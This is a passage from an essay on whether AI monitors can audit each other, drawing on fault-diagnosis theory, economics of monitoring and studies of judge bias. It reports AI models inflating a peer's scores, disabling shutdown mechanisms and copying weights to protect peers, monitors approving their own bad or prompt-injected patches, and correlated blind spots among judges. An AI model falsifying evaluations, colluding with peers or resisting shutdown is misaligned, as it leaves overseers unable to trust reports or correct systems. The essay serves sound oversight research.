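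One outside check can establish that every monitor in a group works. Suppose five monitors form a loop in which each reports that the next one works, and the company independently establishes that one of them, M, works. M's report is then correct, so the next monitor also works and its own report is correct, and so on around the loop. This reasoning holds only if the outside check can detect the flaw the monitors might share and every working monitor's report is correct.

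### Working monitors that make mistakes

The requirement that working units always report correctly is more realistic for a circuit test than for an AI monitor reading another monitor's transcript. Even a single mistake can mislead the company. Suppose that, in the circle of five where each monitor tests the next two, only monitor 1 is faulty, but monitor 5 mistakenly reports that monitor 2 is faulty as well. If at most two monitors are faulty, the reports then fit only the set of monitors 1 and 2, so the company would remove monitor 2 even though it works.

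More tests can protect against this. If every monitor tests every other, the company runs 20 tests instead of ten. For any two possible sets of faulty monitors, each with at most two members, the monitors outside both sets then give at least three reports that should differ depending on which set is faulty. If a working monitor makes one mistaken report, the true set fits the results with only that one mistake, while any other set would require at least two. The company can therefore still identify up to two faulty monitors despite one mistaken report by a working monitor.

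Some variants treat passing and failing test results differently. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) considers networks in which a faulty process stops. A process that replies properly to a test is working, but one that doesn't reply may only be slow, so the tester labels it "suspect" rather than "faulty". An AI monitor with a blind spot keeps replying normally, so a company should be more cautious about passing results than this model suggests.

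Other methods allow a small chance of a wrong diagnosis. Thulasiraman and Su describe one in which testers repeat their tests, and the chance of classifying every unit correctly approaches 100% as the network grows. Repetition works well against random errors but does little if M misreads the same transcript the same way each time.

### When nobody outside reads the results

In the original model, a trusted party outside the group collects the reports and works out which units are faulty. If M does this job and is also one of the monitors being tested, a faulty M can announce any diagnosis, regardless of the reports. The company could instead give the job to a small, fixed program, since working out which sets of faulty units fit a pattern of reports requires no judgement about transcripts.

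Engineers removed the central reader in 1984. In the method that Thulasiraman and Su describe, every unit collects the reports and makes its own diagnosis, but accepts information only from units that it has tested and found to be working. Because all working units follow this rule, the reports they accept have passed only through other working units.

This requires more tests. If a working monitor has only t testers, all of them may be faulty, and then no working monitor will accept its reports directly. The survey therefore requires t + 1 testers per monitor. Five monitors with up to two faulty would need at least 15 tests instead of ten.

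The company then receives five diagnoses. If the method has worked and at most two monitors are faulty, at least three diagnoses are correct and identical, so the company can accept the diagnosis that at least three monitors share. A vote works on the diagnoses, although it failed on the original reports, because each working monitor has already taken all the evidence into account. The vote still fails if three monitors share a flaw.

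### Guardians in a circle

In their model, the engineers assume that a working unit will run its tests and report the results. Economists ask why a guardian would do that if neglecting the job is easier or taking bribes pays better.

Hurwicz's Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), starts from the Roman poet Juvenal's question in its title. If each guardian needs another guardian, the series never ends. Hurwicz suggests that a closed circle of guards could avoid this. With three guards, the first protects a treasure and checks on the third, the second checks on the first, and the third checks on the second.

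Hurwicz concludes that the circle succeeds if watching a guard makes that guard truthful, but doesn't prove that the guards would choose to watch. Their choice can depend on whether the others are watching. Suppose guards pay $1 to watch and lose $5 if another guard catches them neglecting the job. If the other two are watching, each guard does better to watch too, so honest watching is a Nash equilibrium. But if nobody is watching, a guard who starts alone pays $1 and avoids no penalty, so universal neglect is also an equilibrium.

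Hurwicz also rejects the common claim that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself. People who make this claim usually consider only the moves that the rules allow. A guard may gain nothing from any other permitted move but still gain by taking a bribe. Enforcement succeeds only if the penalties and rewards also make forbidden moves less attractive.

Hurwicz describes several ways this can happen. Some people, whom Hurwicz calls intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power to discourage it in others. Voters can remove officials who fail to supervise their staff. Ordinary ambition can also help. In one example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials then ran a sting operation, which exposed the corruption and advanced their own careers.

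Strulovici (2021) objects in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that guards in a circle can collude, partly because each indirectly controls its own guard. The paper proves a stronger result for chains in which each guard has a new guard above it. Suppose a thief faces a $100 fine if a guard exposes the theft. The guard's reward must be at least $100, or the thief could offer a larger bribe. But a reward that large tempts the guard to accuse people without investigating, so a second guard must check for false accusations. The second guard won't catch all of them, so the fine for a false accusation must be more than $100. The second guard's reward must then be at least as large as that fine, and the same problem arises one level up.

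The rewards therefore have to keep growing. Strulovici proves that if they are bounded and investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, then in every equilibrium without bribery, no guard in the chain investigates and reports truthfully. The result assumes that guards care only about money and effort, not ethics, and can make corrupt deals with their neighbours in the chain. It does not rule out Hurwicz's intervenors, so Strulovici takes it as evidence that institutions depend on ethical behaviour.

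### Secretly planted violations

In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010 working paper; 2012 journal article) builds something like a sting operation into the monitor's contract. Suppose Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count the money. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting.

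To solve this, Ann secretly takes some money from the till on certain nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

In a more detailed version, an owner employs Friday to work and Robinson to monitor him. Monitoring costs Robinson effort worth $1. Suppose the owner tells Friday to work 90% of the time and secretly tells him to shirk the other 10%. Robinson receives about $1.11 for correctly reporting that Friday worked, $10 for correctly reporting that he shirked, and nothing for a wrong report.

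If Robinson monitors, he earns $2 on average, or $1 after subtracting his effort. If he always reports "worked" or always reports "shirked" without looking, he earns $1 on average with no effort, so monitoring and guessing are equally good for him. If the owner doubled the payments, monitoring would leave him with $3 and guessing with $2, so he would prefer to monitor.

The contract needs several assumptions about incentives:

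- The owner is committed to paying as promised.
- Robinson doesn't find out what the owner told Friday.
- Robinson and Friday care about their average pay and don't mind risk.
- The owner can afford large payments. If the owner plants a violation only 1% of the time, the payment for reporting it correctly rises to $100.

Collusion is the scheme's main weakness. If Friday tells Robinson what he has been instructed to do, Robinson can report correctly without monitoring. Rahman acknowledges this but notes that there is still an equilibrium in which the two don't share this information. Strulovici adds that the scheme is vulnerable to corrupt deals between the owner and the worker.

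Planted violations also reduce output, because Friday does no work when the owner tells him to shirk. Rahman suggests that the owner could instead ask Friday to do something harmless that Robinson would notice, such as changing the colour of his socks. Real organisations plant harmless violations too. US airport security has put images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and companies test AI monitors with synthetic attacks.

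Rahman also answers the worry that someone must then monitor the monitor's monitor. Suppose Robinson finds a shortcut that the owner can't detect because it produces the same reports as proper monitoring, with the same probabilities, whatever Friday does. The shortcut still reveals whether Friday shirked, so nobody has to prevent it. Robinson might find a shortcut to the shortcut, but if he has only finitely many options, there must be some adequate way of monitoring that he can't profitably and undetectably abandon. If a shortcut does change the reports, the owner can use the contract to discourage it.

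These economic models apply to AI only if the monitors respond to something the company controls, such as rewards in training or the threat of replacement. Copies of M may also find it easier to collude than unrelated monitors would, since one copy can predict what another will report without exchanging messages. Incentives can only change what a monitor chooses to do. If M examines a transcript carefully and fails to recognise the sabotage in it, a larger reward won't help, but a planted example of the same sabotage would show that M misses it.

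## How language models judge themselves and their kind

Any scheme in which monitors test one another depends on how many of them share a flaw. How common shared flaws are among language models cannot be determined by mathematical proof, so researchers have tried to measure it. They ask models to judge their own work, the work of related models and the performance of other AI agents, then compare the verdicts with software tests, answer keys, human ratings or the verdicts of unrelated models.

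### A model that reviews its own turn

Suppose A1 writes a software patch, and the company then asks A1, in the same conversation, whether the patch is safe to install. A1 is auditing the same instance, which is the narrowest kind of self-audit. Coding agents already review their own work this way. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether the arrangement makes a review more lenient. They had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions in different formats:

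- In a new conversation, a user presents the action and asks for a rating.
- In the "previous turn" format, the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the "same turn" format, the model produces the action and rates it within a single reply.

The action is the same in each format, so its quality and style can't explain a difference between the ratings. Khullar and colleagues say a model has self-attribution bias if it rates the same action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model took it.

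In one experiment, the models wrote patches for software issues from SWE-bench, a collection that comes with tests. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible. The models rated the correctness of their own patches out of 10, and the SWE-bench tests showed which patches worked.

Khullar and colleagues scored the ratings with a standard measure called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always rates good patches above bad ones scores 1. The score was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, so the share of pairs that the monitor put in the wrong order rose from about 1% to 8% and then 11%.

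The ratings of bad patches rose more than those of good ones, so the two groups overlapped more and no threshold could separate them as well as before. If every rating had risen by two points, the order would have stayed the same, and a company could have corrected for the bias by raising its threshold by the same amount.

In another experiment, on security, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that looked like maintainers' notes but contained unsafe instructions, such as to run system commands in an insecure way. They kept the cases where a model followed the comment and wrote a vulnerable patch, then asked the monitor whether to approve the patch. In one setting, the monitor was five times as likely to approve it when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own.

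In a simulation where a model handled company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

### Why the usual tests miss this bias

Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. In a new conversation, a model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no one as the author. Removing names from transcripts would therefore do little to prevent the bias.

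The bias depended partly on who had actually written the patch. When Khullar and colleagues placed one model's patch in another model's earlier turn, the bias often disappeared. In the SWE-bench comparison, a monitor rating another model's patches scored 0.99 even in the previous-turn and same-turn formats. The models seem to recognise their own work in some way, and to become lenient mostly when the conversation also implies that the work is theirs.

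Testing a monitor on a fixed collection of examples can miss its leniency toward its own work, because other models or people usually wrote the examples. Suppose bad patches average a rating of 3 in such a test and good ones average 8, so the company decides to approve anything above 5. In use, the monitor rates patches it has just written, and the bad ones now average 6, so most of them pass. To find the problem, the company has to have the monitor write patches and rate them in the format the company will use, then compare the ratings with an outside check such as a test suite.

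Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of code. Longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases, but not consistently. They suggest that long reasoning may make the conversation look less like one the model would have produced.

An easy remedy is to copy the action and the transcript into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. Developers may be tempted to skip this step because a follow-up question in the old conversation can reuse computation the service has already done. The experiments used simple prompts and short tasks, so the size of the bias in an agent that has worked for days is unknown. Some models also showed no bias in some settings.

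Khullar and colleagues argue that these models are very unlikely to have been scheming, yet the result resembled collusion because a monitor cleared its own bad actions. If a company catches M doing this, it therefore has only weak evidence that M is scheming. M may also be lenient towards its own actions even if the company has ruled out scheming.

### The same weights in a new conversation

Starting a new conversation does not remove a bias that is in the weights.

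*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defined two terms that later work has kept. Self-preference means that a model favours its own output over texts by other models or by people, and self-recognition means that it can tell its own output apart from theirs. "Self" here means only the same underlying model, and the paper does not claim that the model has any idea of itself. A model could show either trait without the other. According to Khullar and colleagues, the study found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and that recognition and preference were linked.

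A simpler explanation for the preference is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it tends to assign high probabilities to its own text. If a judge gives higher ratings to text it assigns a high probability, it will favour its own answers even without recognising them. In that case, hiding the author's name wouldn't help, but having someone else rewrite the answers in a common style might.

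A model's preference for its own answers may also be justified. If M solves 90% of a set of problems and a rival solves 70%, M should usually prefer its own answer when the two disagree. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) separates justified from harmful preference using tasks with checkable answers. It counts a preference as harmful when the model favours its own answer although that answer is objectively worse. Much of the preference in capable models was justified, and models that were better at a task were also better at judging it.

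The harmful bias persisted, especially on problems where the judge's own attempt had gone wrong. Stronger models made fewer such mistakes but showed more harmful bias when they did. If the company asks M to review its old verdicts, M's confidence in them will usually be justified, so the few cases where M is defending an error will be harder to notice.

Chen and colleagues also found that a long chain of reasoning before the judgement reduced harmful self-preference, whereas it did not reliably reduce self-attribution bias. Both results can hold because the tasks differ. When a model compares two answers, more reasoning gives it a chance to solve the problem again and find its mistake. When it rates an action from its own earlier turn, the conversation still implies that the action is its own, however long it reasons.

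Some models are biased against themselves. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured 20 models on a scale where zero means no bias. Eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three scored close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest bias towards itself, at 0.307, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself, at −0.229. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), which covers what appears to be the same study, by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reports that more advanced models were no less biased and could be more biased.

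A company therefore can't assume that M will be too lenient with A1 and A2, which run on the same weights. It has to measure M's bias, and measure it again when the model changes. A harsh monitor wastes reviewers' time by flagging sound agents. But if M is known to be harsh on its own kind, a "sound" verdict from M on A1 is better evidence than the same verdict from a lenient monitor.

### Favouring the family

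Using a different model from the same developer avoids self-preference in the strict sense, since the judge no longer rates its own text. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges also favour other models from their own family. It used a regression, a statistical method that splits each rating into parts. One part reflects the quality of the answer, another applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and a third applies only when a different model from the judge's family wrote it.

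Bias has to be separated from real differences in quality because average ratings can hide bias or exaggerate it. Suppose a judge, M, gives its own answers an average of 7 and other models' answers an average of 7. M looks fair, but if its answers are a point worse, it has given itself an extra point. If its answers are a point better and it rates them two points higher, only half of the gap is bias. Khullar and colleagues found bias towards whole families of models as well as towards the judge itself.

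*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examined family preference using two sizes of model from each of four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge evaluated its own output.

The obvious way to measure favouritism is to ask whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others. By that measure, Qwen's judge looked heavily biased and Yi's looked fair. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, and the measure followed quality almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95. Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers fixed and changed the judge:

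| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Yi's judge picked its relatives' answers about half the time, while the other judges picked those answers only 42% of the time, so its nearly even split may still reflect favoritism.

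The differences might still reflect quality that the other judges missed. To check, Awuni and colleagues had people compare a sample of answers without knowing which models had written them. Adding the human ratings to the analysis did not reduce the family effect. This evidence is useful but limited, because the two annotators they relied on agreed on only about two-thirds of the items.

Familiarity may account for part of the effect. On average, a judge assigned each token about twice as high a probability in answers from related models as in answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%, though they don't claim that familiarity caused that share of it.

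The average family effect of 6.7 points is small for a single verdict but large enough to matter in a close comparison. The choice of judges changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a panel with equal numbers from each family. The order of the answers mattered much more than family. When the experimenters swapped the two answers, the winner changed in 55% of all judgements and 79% of Gemma's. A company that worries about M's loyalty to A3 and A4 should also check for ordinary defects like this one.

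These judges chose the better of two chat answers. A judge could easily prefer a related model's writing without overlooking that model's sabotage. The study also used older open models, so its numbers may not hold for the monitors that companies run now.

### Making the same mistakes

A judge with no favouritism can still overrate a similar model. Suppose M mistakes a command that deletes files for one that only lists them. A3 makes the same mistake and runs the command. M then reviews the transcript and finds no error.

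Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both models were wrong | Agreement expected from random guessing |
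|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace (349 models) | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% |

On the HuggingFace leaderboard, models agreed more often when they had the same developer (by about 7 percentage points) or the same basic architecture (by about 8). These increases are modest, and the agreement rate was already far above chance, so most of the shared error remains when models come from unrelated developers. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures.

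Models with different family labels can also be very similar. A Google model, text-unicorn, and a model from the company Writer, palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A company that chose A5's developer for its independence could therefore be using a close copy of M without knowing it. Comparing the two models' errors is one way to check.

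Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating was especially strong for models from the judge's own provider. Each judge also underrated models that were more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

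In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favour similar models when judging their answers. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, using only their own knowledge. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their true accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

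The same pattern held for models outside the family. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges and stayed statistically significant for all of them. Goel and colleagues note that this does not establish that similarity causes the higher scores. To show that, someone would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

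They also compared 130 models and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. This trend is bad for monitoring because people rely on AI monitors most when the systems are too capable for people to check.

### What a second monitor adds

A short formula shows how much shared mistakes cost. Suppose M and N each miss a share p of flawed transcripts, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, the misses are independent. If r is 1, M and N miss exactly the same transcripts. The share that both miss is

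p² + r·p(1 − p).

This follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of the two misses is the share that both monitors miss minus p², the share both would miss if they were independent. Dividing this by the variance, p(1 − p), gives r, and rearranging gives the formula.

If each monitor misses 10% of flawed transcripts, the results are:

| Correlation r | Share that both miss | Chance that N misses a transcript that M missed |
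|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If monitors M and N each miss 10% of flawed transcripts and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, N catches just under half of the flawed transcripts that M misses. If their misses were independent, N would catch nine-tenths of them. A less accurate monitor can therefore be a better addition to M if its misses are less correlated with M's. If N misses 20% of flawed transcripts but its misses are independent of M's, both miss only 2%, compared with 5.5% in the correlated case.

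Goel and colleagues measure similarity with a refinement of r. They started from an older measure, error consistency, which takes the rate at which two models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the rate expected by chance, and divides by the largest possible excess over chance. If M and N each miss 10%, they would agree by chance on 82% of the transcripts, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For two monitors with equal miss rates, error consistency always equals r. Goel and colleagues improve on it for multiple-choice questions by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities the models give each option.

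To estimate r, a company needs transcripts it knows to be flawed, and the flaws should resemble the ones it worries about. Two monitors might make unrelated mistakes on exam questions and still both miss a kind of sabotage that neither developer had considered. A value of r from a public leaderboard is therefore a rough guide at best.

Recent results suggest that adding models often helps less than people expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

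On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. According to the study, no voting rule can recover this knowledge without outside help, because nothing identifies the right answer. Monitoring is slightly different, because a company can send a transcript to a human reviewer if even one monitor flags it. The company would then benefit when only one monitor notices a problem, but would also have to review every false alarm from all 15.

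Newer models from different developers show a similar pattern. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a December 2026 study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The panel of eight agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

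When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human reviewers' ratings. Wei and colleagues also had nine models make the final decision on each paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when given AI reviews, and on 5.8% when given human reviews. These figures measure agreement with people, who also make mistakes, and the AI reviewers got no credit for weaknesses that only they noticed. Even so, the results suggest that a company should collect each monitor's verdict before the monitors see one another's, and should not treat a later consensus as extra evidence.

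### Scoring a peer that a low score would shut down

In the cases so far, the judge had no apparent reason to favour a particular verdict. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, studies what happens when an honest score would lead to the shutdown of another AI agent. It reports that all eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect the other agent without being asked to, which it calls peer-preservation. Giving a false score, the behaviour relevant here, was one of several kinds of protection tested.

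In one of the scoring tasks, the model marks 20 of its peer's outputs against a benchmark, and the company will retire the peer if its score falls below a threshold. The experimenters chose outputs that deserve to fail. In another task, the model summarises a year of financial data for which the peer is responsible and grades the result from A to C. The data show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, which triggers a shutdown. The model also learns how well it has worked with the peer in the past, for example from a company file that includes a trust score for the relationship.

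Models sometimes protected even uncooperative peers, though less often than peers they had worked well with. The paper's headline rate of up to 99% covers every kind of protective behaviour, not just score inflation. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, gives a rate of 99.7% for one model disabling a shutdown mechanism. Kahn also reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons to mark wrong answers as correct, and wrote in its reasoning that this would lift the peer above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to complete such tasks and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal leaves the company without a verdict, but it is much easier to notice than a false verdict.

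*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiments on five of the models. It confirmed that models favour peers in their evaluations, especially peers with a good record. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran their original set-up on Gemini 3 Flash, their results also differed from those they had published, perhaps because Google had changed the model in the meantime. The replication also found peer-preservation in a newer model, Kimi K3, but it reports this for copying a peer's weights to another server, not for scoring.

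The replication's most informative addition was a test of four models that changed only the peer, replacing the AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the human to a similar extent. This counts against the idea that M would shield A3 out of loyalty to other AI systems. It fits better with a general reluctance to harm a colleague, which might come from safety training that models apply too broadly. Kahn reports that Potter and colleagues list that possibility along with role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data and a real drive to preserve other models. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team does not know which explanation is right.

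Another objection is that the setting is artificial. The experiments take place at a fictional company, the peer always deserves to fail, and the materials mention both the friendship and the shutdown. A model might treat this as a story in which it should save its friend. Kahn also cites Google DeepMind research which found that the self-preserving scheming in earlier reports depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal, and almost disappeared without that wording. Song replied that the peer-preservation prompts contained no such wording, which answers that criticism but not the broader one about the staged scenario.

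Not every experiment finds the behaviour in every model. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Rundong Yang gave shutdown decisions to GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Some overrode the instructions strategically, some refused on ethical grounds and some complied fully. Yang also had the models evaluate themselves, with and without information about a peer. GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1% of cases without that information and in 43% with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. A self-audit that looks honest when the monitor is tested alone could therefore become much less honest once the monitor knows about the rest of the fleet.

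In all these experiments, the model knew what its verdict would lead to. A company can withhold that information by asking M only whether A3's outputs meet the benchmark, leaving out M's history with A3, and having a separate program apply the threshold. M might still guess the consequences, so the company should also plant outputs with known correct scores and check whether M scores them differently when a shutdown depends on the result.

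## What a self-audit is worth when no outside auditor exists

The checks that expose a biased monitor all use something besides the monitor's own opinion, such as a test suite, an answer key or an unrelated model. Without such checks, M's report on itself may be the only evidence a company has about M. The report's value depends on how much more often a sound monitor would give it than a flawed monitor would.

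### The evidence in a pass and in a confession

Suppose the company starts with a 10% chance that M is flawed. Imagine 1,000 monitors like M, of which 900 are sound and 100 are flawed. With some made-up but plausible rates, they give these results:

| Result | Sound monitors | Flawed monitors | Chance that a monitor with this result is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes itself | 882 | 98 | 10% |
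| Passes an outside test | 855 | 40 | 4.5% |
| Fails the outside test | 45 | 60 | 57% |
| Confesses to hiding an agent's mistake | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| Denies hiding any mistake | 899 | 95 | 9.6% |

In the first row, 98% of each group pass themselves. Flawed monitors make up a tenth of the passes, the same share as in the original thousand, so the company has learned nothing. Asking M again won't help if sound and flawed monitors are equally likely to repeat their first answer.

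The outside test does better because 95% of sound monitors pass it and only 40% of flawed ones do. A second outside test would lower the 4.5% to about 1.9% if each monitor's two results were independent, but it would add nothing if the same monitors passed both.

A confession can be strong evidence even from a monitor that the company wouldn't trust to clear itself, because a sound monitor has little reason to confess. A denial barely changes the odds. The chances after a confession and after a denial, weighted by how often each occurs, must average out to the original 10%, so a rare confession can move the estimate much further than a common denial can.

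Taylor, the lead author of *Loss of Oversight*, writes that when today's AIs deliberately do something bad, people can usually catch them, for example by reading their reasoning or because the AIs admit it. Flaws that a model is unaware of are usually much harder to find. A monitor with a blind spot will sincerely deny having one, so its denial is no evidence that the blind spot is absent.

Confessions also lose their value if sound monitors make them too. If an insistent questioner can get a false confession from 5% of sound monitors, then 45 sound and 5 flawed monitors confess, and the chance that a confessing monitor is flawed is back at 10%. A confession is most useful when it names an act the company can check, such as a deletion on a particular date, because the company can then use the file log as evidence instead of depending on M's word.

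The hardest figure in the table to obtain is the 40% of flawed monitors that pass the outside test. If 80% passed, a pass would lower the chance of a flaw only to 8.6%. To estimate this rate, the company needs monitors that it knows are flawed, and it usually has to build some. Researchers do something similar in auditing games, where investigators examine models whose secrets the organisers already know. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an auditing game in December 2025 that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

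### Gauges that confirm themselves

Philosophers have long asked whether people can show that their own faculties are reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared using reason to defend reason with asking a man whether he is honest. The man would say yes whether or not he was honest.

A less obvious version uses a track record. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines checking a large sample of beliefs formed through the senses. If 97% prove true, perception seems reliable. But to check whether there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, someone has to look. Using a camera doesn't avoid this, because someone has to look at the photograph. Alston calls the argument epistemically circular because anyone defending its premises must eventually assume that perception is reliable.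 It isn't logically circular, because that assumption isn't one of the premises.

M could make the same kind of argument by rereading 500 of its old verdicts, agreeing with 485 and reporting that it is 97% accurate.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gives a simpler example. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge but has no evidence that it is reliable. Each time she looks, she notes both that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, which she believes only because of the gauge. After many notes, she concludes that the gauge has never been wrong. Her gauge happens to be accurate, but a gauge stuck on "full" would have produced the same perfect record.

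Some faults would show up in such a record. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that a randomly unreliable sense would reveal itself by producing many inconsistent beliefs. Similarly, M can expose its random errors by rereading old transcripts. If M gets a random 10% of its sound-or-flawed verdicts wrong, two independent readings of the same transcripts will disagree about 18% of the time, but if it always misreads the same 10%, the two readings will agree completely. A self-audit can therefore find inconsistency in M, but agreement is poor evidence that M is right.

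### Whether some circularity is unavoidable

The obvious way to rule out Roxanne's reasoning is to require that people know a source is reliable before they rely on it. Stewart Cohen points out that theories of knowledge without some requirement of this kind make it too easy to know that a source is reliable. But the strict requirement seems to leave people knowing nothing. To learn that a source is reliable, they must first know that some of its outputs are true, which requires either the same source or another one that needs checking in turn, and nobody has endless sources.

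Some philosophers conclude that everyone has to accept a little circularity. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source, and finds it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are all basic. On this view, people can be justified in trusting a basic source if it is in fact reliable. But Alston admits that a crystal-ball gazer could make the same conditional claim, so the argument doesn't help people decide which sources to trust. Lynch and Silva (2016) argue that accepting circular justification has even more serious drawbacks than Alston thought.

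The reply fairly answers someone who rejects human auditors merely because they have to rely on human reasoning, but it doesn't put M in the same position. Roxanne's gauge is not a basic source for her, because she could measure the fuel with a dipstick. Likewise, M is not a basic source for the company as long as the company can check some of M's verdicts without using M. The risk is that M gradually becomes one as more of those checks come to depend on it.

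A company with no alternative may still be right to use M, since an imperfect monitor can be better than none. That is a reason to act on M's verdicts, but it isn't evidence that they are correct. If the company finds a reason to doubt M, M's own verdicts can't restore confidence, just as a person who suspects a fault in their colour vision can't settle the matter by looking at more colours.

### Why a rational monitor cannot call itself mostly wrong

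Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish learning that a faculty of one's own is unreliable, meaning it doesn't track the truth very well, from learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning it tends to be wrong. Someone who learns that a faculty is unreliable should hold the beliefs it produces less firmly. How much less depends on how unreliable it is and what other sources are available.

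Suppose M learns that it is anti-reliable about A4, because A4 always does the opposite of whatever M concludes about it. Any definite conclusion then gives M reason to reject it, so the only stable response is to suspend judgement, which for M means answering "undetermined". Egan and Elga conclude that one can reasonably regard someone else as an anti-expert, a person who is reliably wrong about some subject, but never oneself.

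They also prove limits on how mistaken one can reasonably think oneself. A simple limit of this kind follows from averages. If M is at least 90% confident in each of 100 verdicts, it must expect at most 10 of them to be wrong. If it also gave a 30% chance to half or more being wrong, it would have to expect at least 15 wrong verdicts, because 30% of 50 is 15. To be consistent, M can give at most a 20% chance to half or more being wrong.

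A consistent, confident M will therefore report that its current verdicts are mostly right, whether or not they are. The company can reasonably believe they are mostly wrong, because it has no stake in them and can compare them with the facts.

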